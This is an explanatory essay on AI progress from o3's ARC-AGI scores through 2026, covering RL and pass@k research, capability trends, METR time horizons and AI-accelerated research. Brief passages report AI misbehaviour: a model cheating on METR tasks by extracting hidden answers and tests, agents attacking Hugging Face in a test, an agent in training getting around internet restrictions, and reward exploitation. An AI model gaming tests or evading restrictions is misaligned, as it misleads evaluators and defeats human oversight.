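OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 with results on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that people find easy. Each puzzle requires working out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. The best scores of OpenAI's GPT models had risen only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. ARC Prize, the non-profit foundation behind the test, ran o3 on 100 unpublished tasks. Its *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports scores of 75.7% with 6 attempts per task and 87.5% with 1,024.

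The second setting used about 172 times as much compute and scored 11.8 points higher, a gain of about 5 points for every tenfold increase in compute. All of the extra compute went into making 1,024 attempts per task instead of six, because the average attempt took about 56,000 tokens in both settings. Six attempts were enough for most of the improvement over GPT-4o. They cost about $26 per task by ARC Prize's current estimate, compared with about $5 for a person, and 1,024 attempts cost about $4,560.

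ARC Prize has revised these cost estimates twice. It originally estimated $6,677 for the six-attempt run on 400 public tasks, the figure Willison (2024) quotes in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*. The current table lists $66,772 for the same run. That figure seems to be left over from the first revision, because the other entries match the latest price of $80 per million tokens, at which this run would cost about $8,900.

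OpenAI had trained this o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was also a different model. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), it scored 41% at the low setting and 53% at the medium setting, though at medium it returned no answer for 7 of the 100 tasks. At the high setting it answered too few tasks for a fair score.

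The December result therefore overstated what customers would get. But the released model, which OpenAI did not train directly on the puzzles, still scored about ten times as high as GPT-4o. It scored below 3% at both settings on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the test, so the new skill was far from general in April 2025.

### What outsiders could have known in 2023

The main ideas behind reasoning models were public before 2024. Minerva's majority voting in 2022 was an early use of extra inference compute. In May 2023 OpenAI published "Let's Verify Step by Step", a paper on checking a model's reasoning one step at a time. AI Archive's *The New Paradigm (Test Time Compute)* lists that paper among earlier proposals for using more computation to answer questions. According to ARC Prize, Demis Hassabis hinted in a June 2023 interview that Google DeepMind was working on language models that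 could search through possible lines of reasoning.

Researchers had long wanted to combine language models with the kind of reinforcement learning behind AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* calls this combination a "holy grail" for many leading labs. On the day o1 was released, Jason Rute wrote in *OpenAI "Learning to Reason with LLMs"*, an online discussion opened by van Doorn (2024), that the model's approach closely resembled what already worked for formal theorem proving, where software can check every proof.

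The most dramatic clue, news of an OpenAI project called Q*, was also the least informative. Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) reported in November that OpenAI researchers had written to the board about a discovery they said could threaten humanity. Reuters acknowledged in its story in The Jerusalem Post that it had not seen the letter. According to Fortune (2023), OpenAI then acknowledged Q* in an internal email, and some employees thought it might be a breakthrough. Accounts of the project mentioned success at school mathematics, but GPT-4 was already good at that. Some outsiders guessed from the name that Q* combined two older algorithms, Q-learning and A*, but DeepSeek's training loop does not work that way.

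A careful observer at the end of 2023 could have expected the leading companies to try reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The size and timing of the gain were much harder to foresee. Even someone who had found the right papers could have been wrong about the method, since DeepSeek rewarded only the final answer and its format and did not use a model to judge the reasoning steps. The available evidence justified giving more probability to very high scores in mathematics and programming in 2024, but not a confident prediction of o1.

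### Whether the training adds ability

The sceptic in Patel's debate had doubted that reinforcement learning can add new abilities. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem, before and after the training. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

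The trained models did better with one attempt, but the "base" models, which lacked this training, overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts on every benchmark and in every model family tested. On one set of technical problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen. The base model solves the first in 10% of attempts and the second in 1%. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. The average score with one attempt rises from 5.5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve the first and has a 92% chance of solving the second, while the trained model can solve only the first.

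Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made models more reliable on problems they could already solve but did not add new reasoning abilities. They found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's worked solutions, did expand the range of problems a model could solve. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) repeated the main comparison on two small models and got the same result.

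*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) argues that when answers are numbers, a large enough k rewards guessing, which could inflate the base models' scores. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses at a problem have a 64% chance of including the right answer. But Yue and colleagues had read the working on the hardest problems that the models sometimes solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems. They found the same pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. Guessing is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result.

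A different objection is that pass@k can hide new abilities. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues that continued training on problems a model already solves makes its answers less varied, which lowers pass@256 even if the model has learned something new. The model became able to solve some problems it could not solve at first, but lost the ability to solve others. When the researchers used only updates from problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's.

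Some of the evidence for new abilities rests on too few attempts. In *PRISM* (2026), a model learned to solve programming problems that it had failed in all 16 attempts. *KARL* (2026) reports that a model trained to search for information did better with two attempts than its base model did with 16. But a model that can solve a problem 1% of the time has an 85% chance of failing 16 times in a row, so these results do not show that the base models lacked the ability.

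Experiments with more attempts are more convincing. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), a controlled study, the base model solved none of the problems in the two hardest groups in 1,024 attempts, while the trained model reliably solved such problems within 16. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) trained a model to navigate mazes shown in pictures. The base model never solved mazes needing five or more steps, even in 512 attempts, but training extended its range from two steps to about six. Both studies used artificial tasks, so the results may not carry over to ordinary mathematics. On mathematics problems, *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a model trained with a modified objective solved three problems that neither the base model nor a model trained the usual way solved in 4,096 attempts.

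Models that gain new abilities from this training often lose others. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared base and trained models question by question, mostly with between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts. One trained model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 48 questions that its base model could not, but failed on 175 that the base model could solve. Both solved another 2,388. Losses exceeded gains in all eight comparisons, though only slightly in the larger models. Training could still make models much more reliable. On a set of graph-colouring puzzles, success with one attempt rose from 12% to 96%, although both models solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts.

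The base model in that 1.5-billion-parameter comparison had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions. The comparison therefore measures the effect of extra reinforcement learning on a model that could already reason at length. It is weaker evidence of how a first round of reinforcement learning would affect an ordinary pretrained model.

Two later studies found that most improvements were on problems the base model could sometimes solve. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got right only after training. The base model solved each one within 64 attempts, though longer training did modestly improve reasoning. *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) tested whether models detect when a physics formula no longer applies. Training rarely fixed the kinds of error that the base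 model made in all 64 attempts.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied how the training changes what a model writes. They had a base model with 4 billion parameters write solutions to AIME problems, but substituted the trained model's next token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed only about 4% of the tokens but raised the score from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Making the base model begin with "Alright" alone raised its score to 13.2%. A few tokens can redirect the rest of a solution, so a small change in the model's behaviour can have a large effect on its score.

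Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model lacks an ability if it fails despite exhaustive sampling, and that learning to combine old skills reliably can therefore create a new one. A model that becomes more reliable at each step can go from almost never finishing a long solution to finishing it often, without learning any new kind of step. This is a new ability under the paper's definition, but not under one that counts only new kinds of reasoning.

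The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the debate unresolved but suggests that the result depends on how close a task is to what the base model can already do. That fits most of these experiments. Training mainly makes existing abilities more reliable and sometimes adds new ones near the edge of what the model could do before. Nearly all the evidence comes from models much smaller than o1, and outsiders cannot repeat the test on o1 because they do not have its base model. Either account can explain the 2024 gains, because most benchmarks give a model one attempt, so greater reliability is enough to raise the score.

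### Why the gains were largest where answers can be checked

The training loop needs millions of accurate judgements. In mathematics and programming, a program can make them with little compute. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives this as one reason the method became central to models such as o1 and R1. Even within mathematics, DeepSeek left out proofs because it is hard to check automatically whether they are correct.

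For writing and general helpfulness, DeepSeek used a second model to predict which answers people would prefer. The model being trained could learn to exploit flaws in those predictions and earn high rewards without giving better answers, so DeepSeek used these rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final round. DeepSeek also did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because testing changes to a large program takes so long, and R1 was not much better at software engineering than DeepSeek's earlier model, V3.

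The GPQA scores of o1 suggest that checkable answers alone do not guarantee large gains from training a model to reason. All the questions are multiple-choice, so a program can mark biology as easily as physics. Yet o1 beat GPT-4o by 33 points in physics, 25 in chemistry and only 8 in biology. Physics questions probably require more calculation, where working through many steps helps, while many biology questions may depend on facts that a model cannot work out by reasoning.

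OpenAI also asked people to choose between anonymous answers from o1-preview and GPT-4o to difficult open-ended requests. They strongly preferred o1-preview for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not for some tasks that were mainly about language.

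## Whether the faster pace since 2024 has lasted

At the end of 2024, nobody could tell from the scores whether reasoning models had brought a one-time jump or a lasting increase in the rate of progress. Results from the next two years suggest they brought both.

### The frontier from o1-mini to GPT-6 Astra

Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the 13 reasoning models that set a record on its Capabilities Index (ECI) between September 2024 and June 2026. It fitted another to the 10 models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, that set records among models without reasoning training. The line for reasoning models rises by 14 points a year and the other by 6. When OpenAI released o1-mini on 12 September 2024, the line for reasoning models was already about 5 points higher.

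If there had been only a one-time jump, the frontier would have gone back to gaining 6 points a year from a higher starting point. The table compares that path with Epoch's line and the actual records.

| Date | Jump, then the old rate | Epoch's line | Best released model |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 137 | 137 | 137 (o1-mini) |
| August 2025 | 143 | 150 | 150 (GPT-5) |
| June 2026 | 148 | 162 | 162 (Claude Fable 5) |
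| September 2026 | 150 | 165 | 167 (GPT-6 Astra) |

Epoch used data from 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, so the last row is a small test of the line. Epoch later scored Astra at 167, about 2 points above the line and inside the line's 90% prediction interval of 162 to 171.

The rate also barely changed within the period. The record rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and by 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. The gains still came unevenly. From late April to mid-August 2026 the record rose by less than a point, and the acceleration could have seemed over until Astra came out shortly afterward.

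According to Globaia, a website that charts AI progress, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record to 174 in November. Epoch recalculates every score when it adds models, and the November edition puts GPT-4 at 122 instead of 126, so the 174 can't be compared directly with the September scores. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130) and GPT-5 (150) keep the same scores in every edition. In the November edition, the frontier gained about 6 points a year from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 18 a year from then until GPT-5, and 19 a year since. On these figures too, the faster pace has lasted, with little sign of a further increase.

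### Time horizons beyond METR's longest tasks

METR's measurements cannot show whether time horizons kept doubling every four months or so after the spring of 2026. To locate a model's 50% time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. In January 2026 METR acknowledged that even its enlarged set had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. The frontier reached about 17 hours by April, according to Globaia, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. A model with a true horizon of 20 hours might succeed on nearly the same tasks as one with a true horizon of 60 hours.

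A stricter success rate would not solve the problem. METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

In June 2026 METR (2026) had a different problem measuring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in another it used its intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts.

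Test results can also mislead when agents don't cheat. One study in METR's *Notes* found that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing SWE-bench Verified solutions written by recent AI agents.

METR published a new set of measurements on 20 November, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new set includes far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

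Records of real work suggest much shorter horizons than METR's original tasks do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often its agents complete research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice. He adds that the gap is widening, because the task length at which OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than forecast.

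Fitting a curve like METR's to OpenAI's two groups of tasks gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, not much slower than on METR's tasks. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes. These figures are very rough, because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than those OpenAI reported. But they suggest Naam and the forecasters may be describing different things, because agents sometimes finish much longer tasks than they used to, while the length they can handle reliably has hardly changed.

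Part of the gap in level may arise because METR's times are for people new to a project.

### Why the acceleration might be temporary

The case for a temporary acceleration starts from the amount of computing that reinforcement learning needs. In pretraining, a model gets a correction at every token, but in DeepSeek's reinforcement learning it got a single mark for an answer thousands of tokens long, so it had much less to learn from for the same amount of computing. The philosopher Toby Ord argues, for similar reasons, that reinforcement learning is far less efficient than pretraining.

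Developers could ignore the inefficiency of reinforcement learning while they were doing little of it. Ord estimated in October 2025 that they had scaled it up about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply that cost by about a million, which no company can afford.

Scaling up reinforcement learning stops being cheap when it costs about as much as pretraining. If each costs $100 million, ten times as much reinforcement learning raises the total from $200 million to $1.1 billion. From then on, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the whole training budget.

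*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, calculated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute.

Inference compute has a similar problem. A developer pays to train a model once, but each long chain of reasoning the model writes is an additional cost. Ord pointed out that some models already cost nearly as much per hour as people. If each harder task needs many times more computation, AI systems might be able to do a job years before they are cheap enough to use for it.

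Better training data could also be a one-time gain. Developers have been replacing ordinary web text with material such as worked solutions by specialists. A model learns more from a mathematician's full proof than from an old forum argument, but a company can make this replacement only once.

### Falling costs and other replies

The usual reply is that costs fall quickly once a model can do something at all. Even people who expect the acceleration to end agree that the price of a given level of ability has been falling by about 90% a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 now would cost $10 in two years. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 needed about a fifth as many tokens to reach high scores on SWE-bench Verified as a Claude Sonnet model released about two months earlier. Each token cost up to 1.7 times as much, so the total cost fell by roughly two-thirds.

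Falling prices are a good answer to the worry about the cost of using AI systems, but a weaker one to Ord's argument about training, because they make existing abilities cheaper and his argument is about the cost of the next improvement. Cheaper computation does let the same budget buy more reinforcement learning, but if costs fell tenfold a year, it would still take six years to offset a millionfold increase.

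Defenders of the trend also doubt that longer answers explain most of the gains. In METR's tests, GPT-4o levelled off at tasks of around ten minutes, however many tokens it used, while GPT-5 managed tasks of more than two hours. Extra inference compute could not have closed that gap, so training mattered, but the tests don't show whether further training will stay affordable.

The ECI has not yet shown the predicted slowdown. The frontier rose about as fast in the year after Ord's estimate as in the year before it. Either reinforcement learning had more room to grow than he thought, or something else made up for its limits, such as better data, larger pretraining runs or help from AI in the research itself. His argument is about what must happen eventually, so two years of steady progress do not refute it. The forecast in *METR Time Horizons* is open until the end of 2027.

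### AI systems that help to develop AI

If AI systems speed up AI research, the resulting models could speed it up further. People call this recursive self-improvement, especially when AI systems develop their successors with little or no human help. It cannot have started the acceleration of 2024, which came well before coding agents helped researchers much.

Such a loop keeps accelerating only if research speeds up faster than it gets harder. Suppose each step in ability makes research *g* times as fast, but the next step of the same size takes *d* times as much research because the easier ideas have gone. Each step then takes *d*/*g* times as long as the one before. If *g* is 1.5 and *d* is 1.2, each step takes 20% less time. If *d* is 2 instead, each step takes a third longer, and AI assistance only delays the slowdown. A paper that Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed in July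 2026 models whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself, according to METR's *Notes*.

The developers' own figures mostly show how much work AI does. Globaia reports that Anthropic divided the making of its models into 378 kinds of task and had Claude rate its own share of each. Claude led 26% of the work by August 2026, up from 1% in March. It counted as leading a task if it did most of the work from a general request and a person approved the result. No part of the work was fully automated. Claude's ratings matched those of staff exactly 59% of the time, while two members of staff rating the same task agreed only 35% of the time.

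In October, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. Over 250 working days that would be $600,000, although OpenAI's own cost is lower. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

It is hard to tell from such figures how much research has sped up. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this means coding agents more than doubled each researcher's output. For example, if research output grew with the cube root of the amount of code, eight times the code would double research output. But he assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues at METR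 disagree with his conclusion.

Doubling each researcher's output would not necessarily double the pace of progress. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, which faster coding does not provide.

### METR's study of Anthropic

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but put the gain at less than twofold. It was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two and it called a higher figure plausible, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR reviewed both versions and said that the public one understated the acceleration, KSL reports in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible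 that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. They measured progress using Anthropic's own version of the ECI. According to Globaia, the rate was about 15 points a year before October 2025 and has been about 29 since, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

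METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. In the passages that the blogger thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR adds that it would not be surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times that rate. Most of the earlier period came after the break that Epoch found in April 2024, so if METR is right, this is a second acceleration.

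Epoch's September table of released models shows no second acceleration. One reason may be that Anthropic was catching up. Its best model was 3 points below the record at the end of September 2025 and held the record by June 2026, so Anthropic had to improve faster than the frontier. Bot Mutiny reports that the increase was only 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. METR says this lower figure may be closer to the truth if Anthropic trailed the other developers in 2025, but may be too low if the others had tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks.

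Another reason is that METR's data include unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that finished training between July and October 2026. thezvi grants that the public models alone could show a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos and otherwise no change of pace, but argues that the internal models, which the public cannot test, rule this out.

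The estimate also depends on where the faster period begins. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, the estimated increase was 1.9 times if that period started with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.3 times if it started with Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 4.7, which followed nine days later, was close to the old trend, though it was a weaker model than Mythos. Across METR's alternative analyses, the increase ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

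METR is confident that training compute did not grow faster than before. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though non-AI causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this very weak evidence. METR also warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any speedup measured against that period.

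Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. METR says Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence it had found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret much of it. The finding is still worth taking seriously, partly because METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to thezvi.

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project published calculations, summarised by Globaia, of how much progress 2027 could bring. If the speed-up was a one-time jump and the pace stays at its new level, 2027 would bring roughly two years of progress at the earlier rate. If each gain speeds up the next, the project's model gives four to five years of progress. METR's results fit both scenarios. METR saw no clear obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the obstacles had changed several times during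 the study.

### The pauses of 2026

All these projections assume that companies keep going as fast as they can. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. According to its post *Path to Astra*, it also held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. The Press Trust of India reported that in late September OpenAI announced a wider pause for its most capable models, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access.

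Pauses of this length are too short to show in the long trend. At 14 points a year, delaying everything by two weeks lowers the ECI frontier by about half a point, which is less than the uncertainty in any model's score. A three-month delay would lower it by 3.5 points. According to thezvi in *AI #196*, OpenAI had released new versions of its models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, by late November.

On 12 September Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed, according to The Indian Express. His company, Anthropic, finished training another internal model in September or October. A steady trend may therefore partly reflect competition, and an agreement between companies could slow progress even if research became no harder.

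Such an agreement would need a measure of pace that all the companies accept. OpenAI has proposed improvements in perplexity, which is calculated directly from a pretrained model's loss and measures how well the model predicts text. A limit on perplexity alone would not cover gains from later training. If o1 started from GPT-4o, as Epoch assumes, the two had the same perplexity after pretraining, and the limit would not have applied to the largest gain of 2024.
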